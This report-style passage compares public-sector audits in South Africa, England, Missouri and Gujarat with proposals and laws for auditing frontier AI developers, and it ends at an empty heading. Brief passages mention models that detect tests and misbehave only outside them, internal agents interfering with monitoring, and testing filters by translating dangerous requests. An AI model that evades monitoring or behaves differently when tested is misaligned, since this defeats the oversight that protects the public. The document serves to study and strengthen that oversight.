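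The auditors test only part of what a local body reports. In one municipal audit, the Auditor-General of South Africa (2025) selected a single strategic goal and examined the performance reported against it. A municipality can't assume the rest of its report is sound just because the selected part passed.

Every South African municipality submitted a performance report for 2024–25, which had not always happened. But auditors found material problems (ones serious enough to mislead a reader) in 185 of the reports (73 per cent), according to the Auditor-General of South Africa's *Consolidated General Report on Local Government Audit Outcomes 2024-25*. The auditors let municipalities correct their reports during the audit, but 123 reports (48 per cent) still had material problems afterwards.

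The audits made about a quarter of municipal performance reports usable. The public got better information, but councils had spent the year making decisions with figures from the same unreliable systems. A third of municipalities had no effective system for managing performance information. Of the eight largest cities, only Cape Town and Ekurhuleni avoided material findings on their performance reports. In Johannesburg, where the water utility was losing over 45 per cent of its water, weak reporting made it hard to verify what the utility had achieved, according to GroundUp's *Joburg watches R10-billion flow down the drain*.

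Allowing corrections also gives a municipality's managers less reason to find mistakes before the auditors do. The Auditor-General of South Africa complains that large cities rely on auditors in this way to correct their financial statements. Publishing the figures from before and after correction, as the office does nationally, is a good compromise because readers can see how much of the final quality came from the auditors.

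### England's council ratings

England tried a more ambitious version of the South African approach, scoring almost everything a council did. From 2000, English councils had a legal duty, called "Best Value", to keep improving their services. Central government set well over a hundred performance indicators, such as the share of household waste recycled and the time taken to process a benefit claim. Councils calculated their own figures, and auditors appointed by the Audit Commission, a national body, checked them. An auditor who did not trust a figure could publish a reservation about it.

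By 2006 these checks had three stages. Auditors first reviewed how a council managed its data, then looked for figures that were missing or had changed implausibly since the previous year, and finally compared a sample of indicators with the underlying records. The first two stages took less work and helped auditors decide where to do the more laborious checks.

In 2002 the Commission also introduced Comprehensive Performance Assessment, which rated each council overall as excellent, good, fair, weak or poor. The rating combined the current quality of services with inspectors' judgement of whether the council could improve. In the first round, which covered the 150 counties and other large councils, 22 were rated excellent and 13 poor. Excellent councils got fewer inspections and more freedom over spending, while the government closely supervised the recovery of poor ones.

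The Commission gave each service a mark from 1 to 4. It then multiplied the marks for education and social care by four, those for housing and the environment by two, and those for libraries, benefits and financial management by one. A council therefore lost more points if education dropped by one mark (four points) than if libraries fell from the best mark to the worst (three points). These weights were reasonable, but other reasonable weights would have given some councils near a boundary a different rating.

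### Did higher ratings mean better services?

About half of the 150 councils were rated good or excellent in 2002, and roughly two-thirds were by 2004. Most of the government's indicators improved over the same period. This is only weak evidence on its own that services improved, because the indicators helped determine the ratings and councils had strong reasons to concentrate on them.

In official surveys, the share of residents satisfied with their council fell from about 65 per cent in 2000–01 to about 55 per cent in 2003–04. Satisfaction is a poor measure of service quality because people may be reacting to their tax bills, and the average council tax in England rose by almost 13 per cent in 2003–04 alone. Still, one might have expected a smaller fall if services had improved as much as the ratings suggested.

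*External Constraints on Local Service Standards* (Andrews, Boyne, Law and Walker, 2005) found that social and economic conditions outside councils' control explained some of the differences in their ratings. A well-run council in a poor area could therefore get a lower rating than a mediocre one in a rich suburb. The unadjusted rating may be more useful than an adjusted one to a parent choosing where to live, but it could be seriously unfair to managers if a minister used it to decide which of them to replace.

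Targets also led to gaming. One indicator measured the share of planning applications that a council decided on time, which meant within eight weeks for most of them. Suppose an application needs ten weeks because the developer has to redraw the access road. The council can refuse it in week eight, invite the developer to apply again, and decide the second application in five weeks. It then records two decisions on time, although the developer has waited thirteen weeks instead of ten. The government-commissioned Killian Pretty Review criticised the effects of these targets in 2008. An auditor who checked the dates against council files would not have found the problem, because the dates were correct.

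### The end of the Audit Commission

Councils complained for years about the work involved. In 2006 the government accepted that councils might be reporting on as many as 1,200 measures to central departments and promised to cut the number to about 200. In 2009 the government replaced Comprehensive Performance Assessment with a new assessment of whole areas, which lasted barely a year.

In August 2010 a new government announced that it would abolish the Audit Commission, which it estimated would save £50 million a year. Ministers argued that the Commission had become a tool of central government and that residents could hold councils to account directly. They asked councils to publish every item of spending over £500 so that the public could act as "armchair auditors". The Commission closed in 2015. Private firms took over the financial audits, and England later ran short of local auditors.

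A list of payments can show a resident that the council paid a contractor £40,000 to mend a road, but not whether the council's figure for the condition of its roads is true. Nobody replaced the Commission's routine checks of performance figures or its overall ratings. The government also scrapped the national indicators, so there is no consistent series from before and after the abolition to test whether reporting got worse.

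### Michael Power's objection

Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) is the best-known critique of this kind of oversight. Power argues that large organisations produce too many transactions for anyone to check, so auditors examine the organisation's internal controls instead. The organisation then produces whatever documents show that it has these controls. The auditor certifies the documents and the public feels reassured, although nobody may have looked at the service.

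Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. The paperwork may stop reflecting the real work, so that a treatment plant has an excellent maintenance plan but a broken pump. Or the audit may change the work itself, as staff spend their time on tasks that leave a record.

Green Drop offers some support for the first possibility. The 30 contenders had documents good enough for certification, but their effluent did not meet the standard. In 2017 the Department of Public Works commissioned a nationwide project to prepare its regions for the next audit. The project produced most of the necessary information, including sludge management plans, yet 102 of the department's 115 systems were in a critical state in 2021. Some regions had not shown the inspectors the documents. St Albans, one of the prison plants, scored 81 per cent in the inspection of its physical condition, although its region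 scored only 45 per cent overall.

Auditors can answer Power's objection by measuring the water again. A good maintenance plan will not change the result of an unannounced effluent test. China's automatic air monitors provided a similar check, exposing years of low readings. *South Africa's ability to manage wastewater is collapsing*, published in The Conversation, calls for a public reporting system for water quality after the point of discharge. River measurements would be a useful check because a municipality cannot easily clean up a river for the day of an audit.

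This reply works well against paperwork that is detached from practice, but less well against Power's second worry, because people can neglect whatever the auditor doesn't measure. For example, a treatment plant may have clean effluent because half the town's sewage leaks into a stream before reaching it. *The state of wastewater management in South Africa* (Graham, Pattinson and Still, 2025) identifies serious gaps in the Green Drop data and suggests that members of the public could help with monitoring. More measuring points would make such a leak harder to miss.

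Re-measurement also works only for things that can be measured, such as bacteria in a river. A council's ability to improve, which was half the basis of an English council's rating, cannot be tested this way, so auditors have to judge it from documents and interviews.

### A street plan in Missouri

Sometimes a local body needs a written policy. Rosenbaum's *Local Oversight by State Audit* gives an example from the United States, where state auditors examine how well local governments are run, as well as their accounts. Fairview, a small city in Missouri, had no written policy for repairing its streets. A part-time maintenance man, who was also a former mayor, decided which ones to repair. He held personal grudges and did not repair the streets on the east side.

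In 2022 the Missouri State Auditor spent months examining the city's administration, rated it "poor" and recommended a formal annual plan for street maintenance. The city would have faced no direct penalty for ignoring this advice, but early in 2023 it adopted its first written maintenance policy, with monthly priorities and a four-year plan, and the maintenance man began to follow it.

An auditor who measured the potholes would have learned that the east side was in bad condition, but not why. The written plan took the choice of streets away from one man. But Rosenbaum finds that audits have more effect in some communities than in others, and the account of Fairview's success comes from its own city clerk.

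## What verifying a developer's framework involves

Large AI developers have written policies, called safety frameworks, so an auditor can start by checking whether a company did what it promised in its framework. The auditor can also check whether the company's claims about its models are true and whether the remaining risk is acceptably low. A company may do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

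### One promise, three questions

Suppose a company promises in its framework to install a filter before it releases any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filter must let through no more than one in 10,000 requests for such help. The company must also test the filter, and its safety committee must review the results before the release. The company then releases a model and reports that the filter met the target.

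To assess procedural compliance, meaning whether the company took these steps, the auditor needs the test logs, the committee's minutes and the release records, and has to check that the test and the review came before the release. Interviews also help, because the minutes may not show how long the committee spent on the results. Where possible, the auditor should use records that the safety team cannot edit, such as computing logs that show when the test ran.

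The auditor has to test the filter, because records alone are not enough to establish whether it meets the target. Testing requires access to the model with the filter on, a set of dangerous requests that the company has not seen, and someone qualified to judge the answers. The auditor also has to confirm that customers are using the same filter that the company tested. If engineers loosened it a week after release because it was blocking harmless questions, the company's claim may have been true at release but false by the time of the audit.

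A framework is substantively adequate if the promised steps keep the risk acceptably low. A filter that blocks 99.99 per cent of harmful requests, as promised, might still be inadequate, because someone who sends 1,000 varied requests would have almost a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095). To judge how useful a leaked answer would be, the auditor needs biologists and a version of the model without the filter. The auditor also needs to know how well the company protects the model's weights, since a thief could run a stolen copy without the filter. Even with full access, someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

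Procedural compliance is the cheapest of the three to audit, which is perhaps one reason lawmakers have started with it.

### Looking for rare failures

A filter that fails once in 10,000 requests is hard to catch failing. By the formula for finding a false record in a town's files, an auditor needs about 23,000 independent trials for a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^23,025 ≈ 0.90

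With 200 trials the chance is only 2 per cent, and with 1,000 it is still below 10 per cent.

Sending 23,000 short requests to a model costs little, but an expert who spent one minute judging each answer would need nearly ten working weeks. AI agents are more expensive to test because a single task can take them hours. If each trial cost $10, 23,000 trials would cost $230,000.

The trials also have to be independent. An auditor who rewords the same 50 requests 460 times learns much less than one who writes 23,000 different requests. A skilled tester looking for weaknesses may find a failure in an afternoon that random testing would miss, but this doesn't show how often the failure happens in ordinary use. If a model can detect tests and misbehaves only outside them, more trials won't reveal the misbehaviour.

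If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks will happen about 100 times a day. The auditor therefore has to judge the company's processes as well as its models' outputs, including whether anyone would notice a failure, who would get the alert, and whether that person could stop the agent.

An auditor can test some of these processes directly, for example by inserting 50 simulated failures into the monitoring system without warning the staff. If the staff catch 45, the auditor has a rough measure of how well the monitoring works without waiting for a real failure. But real failures may be harder to spot than simulated ones, and agents may interfere with the monitoring, as some of OpenAI's internal agents did. Michael Power's objection that a company can produce good paperwork for its auditors also applies to process checks, so these checks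 should supplement tests of the model rather than replace them.

### What "Frontier AI Auditing" proposes

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed plan for how outsiders could do this work. They define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, which include the company's own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The definition can therefore cover all three questions, but an auditor can judge adequacy only if one of those standards describes what is adequate.

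The plan covers more than catastrophic risk. Auditors would examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Brundage and colleagues judge that SB 53 and the RAISE Act fully cover only information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out the social harms.

Auditors would also examine the whole company. An auditor can be right about one model and still mislead readers about the company that owns it. In the example of the biology filter, this could happen in several ways:

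- The public model has the filter, but staff use a more powerful model without one.
- The company changes the filter or gives the model new tools after the audit.
- The model refuses a dangerous request, but an agent built on it completes the same task in 20 harmless-looking steps.
- The filter works well, but the company stores the model's weights insecurely.

One of the models in the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, so an auditor who looked only at OpenAI's public products would not have examined it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing use could reveal a large training run that the company had not mentioned.

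### Four levels of assurance

Few readers of an audit can tell how thoroughly the auditor investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, while at the highest they assume it may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
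|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model, with its safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
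| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring, any decision or member of staff | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections, surprise visits, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

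An AAL-1 auditor could spend three weeks attacking the biology filter and report finding no way through it. That result would be useful, but it would provide little evidence about the company's other models or about the filter a month later. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests to check that it had run them as described and had not reported only the best results. The auditor would also confirm that customers were using the model the company had tested.

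At AAL-3 the auditor would see major training runs and releases as they happened, and could investigate anything that looked worrying. AAL-4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties. Brundage and colleagues think countries such as the United States and China might eventually need it to check that each is complying with an AI safety agreement.

They want all frontier AI to get at least an AAL-1 audit, and think the leading companies should soon move up to AAL-2. By January 2026, a few assessments had reached AAL-1, including a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though both dates were uncertain and depended on large investments.

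Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are loose too. METR and some of the other organisations where they work could gain influence or income if outside assessment became normal. Still, they openly describe what each level would miss. An annual bill of several million dollars would also be small for a company that spends billions on training models.

Companies may worry more about leaks than about fees. The auditor could work on the company's premises or on a monitored laptop, as outsiders already do when they examine a company's secrets before a merger. The auditor could also test the model in a secure computing environment that prevents the auditor from copying the model and the company from seeing the test questions. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from a group called OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial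 use.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise get a better report by hiding more.

### Lessons from other industries

Several industries got strict outside checks only after people had died. The United States began requiring drug makers to get approval before selling a new medicine only after one containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues hope AI can get proper audits without a disaster first.

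Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after regulators had let Boeing certify too much of its own work and commercial pressure had overridden safety concerns. One lesson for AI is that an auditor who accepts a company's written assurances adds little to the company's own report.

Penetration testing in computer security is a more encouraging example. Companies hire testers to break into their systems, and good testers look for unexpected ways in instead of working through a checklist. An auditor could test the biology filter the same way, for instance by translating a dangerous request into an obscure language. The company can then fix any weakness found, so its relationship with the tester need not be hostile.

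Financial auditing shows that outsiders can regularly examine highly sensitive information. But auditors failed at Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed after accounting frauds. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors' dependence on a few large clients. They also point to an "expectations gap", in which the public tends to think an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise less. A clearly stated assurance level could narrow this gap for AI, provided that journalists and politicians don't treat "passed an AAL-1 audit" as meaning "safe".

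### The first state audit law

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not start until 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before then.

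The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks and transparency. The report must also describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain the audit's methods. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and the state also receives the redacted copy.

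This is mainly an audit of procedural compliance, since the company still writes the framework. But the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor applying the law as written should therefore check whether important claims about a model are true.

Verifying a developer's framework could be difficult in practice. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, but did not mention staff or the models themselves. An auditor could argue that verifying a claim about a filter requires testing it, but a company could reply that a running model is not a "material". The company may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

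The audit also leaves out a developer's duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, because that rule is in a different section of the law. The auditor would have to look at incidents only as far as the developer's framework covers them, although events in 2026 suggest that unreported or undetected incidents are among the things outsiders most need to know about.

"Substantially complied" is also vague. Suppose a company keeps 49 of its 50 promises but skips the test of its biology filter. By count, it has complied almost perfectly, but the skipped test may have been the most important step. The requirement to list material deviations would help if the auditor gives the test its proper weight.

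### A federal bill with two kinds of audit

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, separates compliance from adequacy. It would require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. Very large developers would also need a licensed private assessor, called an independent verification organization, to judge whether their frameworks, monitoring and safeguards were good enough.

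The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a large developer as one that has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with little revenue, which could train a powerful model without ever meeting Illinois's threshold.

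The adequacy assessments would continue throughout the year, with a report at least every six months. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The assessor would have a right to see staff, systems and documents. It would send each report to the company and a new official at the Department of Commerce at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could temporarily restrict the model.

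Unlike the Illinois law, the bill defines adequate safeguards. A company's safeguards would have to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $100 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 20 per cent, the expected cost is $200 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability with much confidence, so two honest assessors could easily disagree.

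This definition could also excuse a company from taking a cheap precaution. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the 1 per cent risk would save $5 billion in expected costs, but the model already passes without it. The company would also collect much of the benefit, while people who never used the model could bear much of the risk. The Department of Commerce could fix some of these problems, because the bill would have it set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments.

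The bill's original text would have overridden state laws such as SB 53 and SB 315. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full revised text had not appeared by 29 November. If this Congress does not pass the bill before the next one convenes in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

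OpenAI supports the outside assessments in the bill but has not endorsed all of it (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress. One of their House leaders, Ted Lieu, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)).

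### Europe's inspectors and America's promises

The European Union has gone further by letting a public authority examine models itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to check compliance when the company's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

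The Act does not require the AI Office to examine every model regularly, so a developer could go years without an evaluation. The EU's code of practice partly fills this gap, because companies that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate the systemic risks of new models. They can skip this if a new model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe enough, or if they search properly and cannot find a qualified evaluator.

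In the United States, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Each company committed to having internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. A National Law Review analysis points out that the accord is voluntary. It sets no qualifications for auditors, prescribes no tests and does not require companies to publish the results.

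Earlier that month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could watch a safety committee at work instead of reading its minutes a year later, which could come closer to AAL-3 than a three-week test does. But this would depend largely on what each company let the evaluators see and publish, and neither pledge is legally binding.

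The table shows where these arrangements stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who faces outside checks | What the outsider judges | Who does the work | When | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency | An independent auditor that the company hires | Yearly from 2028 | Yes |
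| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Compliance with the Act, and systemic risks | The AI Office or experts it appoints | When the office decides; enforceable since August 2026 | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Systemic risks of new models | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Before release | No, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act |
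| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Large and very large developers | Compliance for both; adequacy for very large developers | An independent auditor; a licensed assessor for adequacy | Compliance yearly, adequacy at least every six months | No, still a bill |
| White House Accord | The companies that signed | Whether internal controls work as intended | An external auditor or evaluator | No deadline | No |
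| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Depends on the terms each company agrees | Third parties working inside the company | Pledged in September 2026 | No |

Illinois will let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule also requires independent audits. The White House Accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it imposes no requirements.

### Flexible audits or a fixed standard

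The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the accord's flexibility as a strength because companies and auditors can change their methods as models change, without waiting for a government to rewrite its rules. An auditor may find a flaw in a company's procedures before anyone gets hurt. If something does go wrong, the audit reports could help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident.

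Voluntary promises may also have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, might be able to punish a company that publicly promised an audit and didn't have one. But the Cato Institute itself asks who would decide whether a company's controls were "robust", the accord's word. It also notes that a new developer could decline to sign.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation also dislikes writing detailed technical standards into law, but prefers the FRONTIER Act's mandatory system. Applicants for an assessor's licence would propose their own tests and methods for the government to approve. This would let methods improve quickly, but assessors might use different tests, so one assessment might be easier to pass than another.

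Two hypothetical companies illustrate the case for a fixed standard. The first promises a filter that lets through no more than one dangerous request in 10,000. An auditor finds that it lets through one in 8,000, so the company has broken its promise. The second promises only "appropriate safeguards", and its filter lets through one dangerous request in 100. An auditor who checks procedural compliance might criticise the first company and pass the second, although the second company's filter lets through dangerous requests at 80 times the rate.

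More access would not solve this problem, because an AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company had kept its promise even if the promise was weak. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need a meaningful set of safety and security standards to measure companies against. Financial auditors check their clients against detailed accounting rules that the clients did not write. In Illinois, AI auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these mostly cover how to gather evidence and report on it, not how often a filter may fail.

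Compliance audits are still worthwhile without a fixed standard. They can expose skipped tests and false claims, and lawmakers would learn from them what companies actually do. But an auditor who finds no violations should state which promises were checked, since readers will otherwise assume that the result covers safety in general.

Governments could also set some parts of the standard now without deciding how much risk is acceptable. They could require every developer to test its models with refusals removed, state how many attempts each test allowed, and give auditors access to the version that customers use. Auditors could still invent better tests, and a company could no longer pass an audit by promising less than these requirements.

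## Who chooses and pays the auditor

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A developer can therefore decide whether to rehire the same auditor. Towns usually have less say in who audits them. South Africa's water department sends the inspectors itself, and England's Audit Commission appointed councils' auditors.

### A client who can go elsewhere

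Suppose an auditor's only clients are four AI companies that each pay it $500,000 a year, and it finds that one of them skipped an important safety test. If the auditor reports this, the company may hire a different auditor next year, and the auditor would lose a quarter of its income. It will probably keep all four clients if it calls the skipped test a minor deviation, so it has a reason to do that even if nobody offers a bribe or mentions the contract.

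Companies can also shop around for an auditor before an audit begins. Auditors known to be lenient then win more business, and strict ones have to become more lenient or find other work.

Credit rating agencies have a similar problem, because the companies they rate often pay them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

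The pressure could be worse in AI because there are so few clients. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, but only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks.

There are several ways to reduce the conflict of interest, and each leaves a gap:

| Remedy | How it works | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An authority draws the auditor from a list | The company offers the auditor a bribe, other work or a job |
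| Common pool | A shared fund pays every auditor a fixed fee | The auditor takes the fee and does little work |
| Re-checks | A second team repeats some of the auditor's measurements | The second team can't measure the same thing again |
| Licensing | Only approved auditors may work, and they can lose their approval | Nobody discovers the bad audits |
| Rotation | The company has to change auditors every few years | The company picks another lenient one |
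| Public auditor | Government staff do the audit | The government lacks skilled staff or wants to protect the industry |

Rotating auditors is most useful for keeping them from becoming too close to a client. Duflo and colleagues mention research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation for companies' financial auditors, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

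### Gujarat's old audits

The best evidence on these remedies comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court created India's first system of private environmental audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Highly polluting plants had to hire an audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. They sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

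On paper, the system already required auditors to be licensed and rotated. Each audit team needed four members with suitable degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

The average payment for an audit was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. At these prices, auditors were apparently leaving out some of the measurements and making up the results.

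Neither the regulator nor industry thought the system worked well. The regulator gave most reports only a formal review because it considered them too inaccurate to use. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them, but the court refused.

### A different way to hire

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new arrangement at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the treatment group and left the other 240 under the old rules as a control group. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010.

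For the treatment group, they made four changes:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited this class of plant themselves, so they had no clients among them to protect.
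4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

The researchers also needed to know how much pollution the control plants were really producing. Near the end of the second year, they sent the colleges to repeat readings at plants in both groups. Nobody had told the auditors that readings at control plants might be repeated, and the results from those plants did not affect the auditors' pay or go to the regulator. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 of the plants, whether or not they had filed audit reports.

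### What the second readings revealed

The legal limit for airborne particles from factory boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of control plants were within the limit, but 59 per cent were over it according to the repeat readings.

The false figures also clustered suspiciously in a narrow range below the limit. Auditors put 73 per cent of the control plants between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, but only 19 per cent of the repeat readings fell in that range. Chinese cities had similarly reported too many days with pollution just below the cut-off for a blue-sky day. Some plants in Gujarat were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because making up a narrow pass cost an auditor less than measuring a very low reading.

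Across all the pollutants, auditors at control plants falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors at treatment plants did so for about 6 per cent of readings, a reduction of 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

Some audit firms worked at both treatment and control plants, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two groups and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a treatment plant than at a control plant. This suggests that the better-paid treatment work had not simply attracted more honest auditors. The firms clearly knew how to measure pollution, and they reported it more honestly when the plant could not dismiss them and someone might repeat their work.

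About 30 per cent of the plants in each group did not file a report, and the new arrangement did not change this. The fall in false reports stayed about the same after the researchers adjusted for differences between plants that filed and plants that didn't.

### Did the plants become cleaner?

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the treatment group relative to the control group. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of organic waste in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment elsewhere. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. These plants discharged 191 on average, and the legal limit was 30.

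Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. Air pollution fell less, and that fall could have been due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution most but often remained over the limit. This makes sense, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

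The size of the effect depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations, but the smaller estimate is still a reason not to treat 0.21 as exact. The evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence on how much cleaner the plants became.

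### Four changes at once

Every treatment plant got all the changes at once, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. There were too few plants to test the changes separately.

There is weaker evidence on two of them. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Nothing similar happened at control plants. But all the treatment plants got this change at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Reports from control plants were also more accurate if the colleges had recently re-checked one of the auditor's clients, which suggests that the risk of a re-check had an effect of its own.

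Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes probably depended on each other. A higher fee alone would not stop a plant from paying extra for a favorable report. Re-checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in work. An auditor assigned at random but paid less than the tests cost would struggle to do them properly.

A government that copied only the cheapest part of the package should therefore not expect false reports to fall by 80 per cent. The old system already required licensing and limited auditors to three years per client, and it still produced the false reports.

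### Factories, towns and AI companies

The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. Towns differ from textile factories in ways that affect the audit. The regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, and had disconnected about a tenth of these factories in the year before the study, but it could hardly close a town's waterworks. A town often can't choose its auditor, though it may choose the laboratory that tests its water. South Africa's proficiency tests for laboratories are a sensible check on that choice.

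Audits of AI developers are harder to re-check than the pollution audits in Gujarat. There, the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and a second team could use the same equipment in the same place. Two honest teams testing an AI model for dangerous abilities may get different results because one is more skilled. If the developer changed the model between the tests, neither team could tell whether the other had been wrong. To make re-checks possible, the developer would have to keep an exact copy of the version the auditor tested.

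Paying auditors for accuracy would be even harder. An auditor could be paid for matching a second team's count of how many dangerous requests got past a filter. But there is no comparable count for checking an auditor's judgment of whether a company's managers take safety seriously, and auditors might neglect such questions if their pay depended only on results that can be counted.

The conflict of interest carries over to AI, since an AI company can also dismiss an auditor whose findings it dislikes. Random assignment and fixed pay would weaken the threat of dismissal even if no one could measure the auditor's accuracy well. The experiment is therefore relevant to auditing language models as well as boilers, but it would be a mistake to expect results of the same size.

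### California's registry and credential

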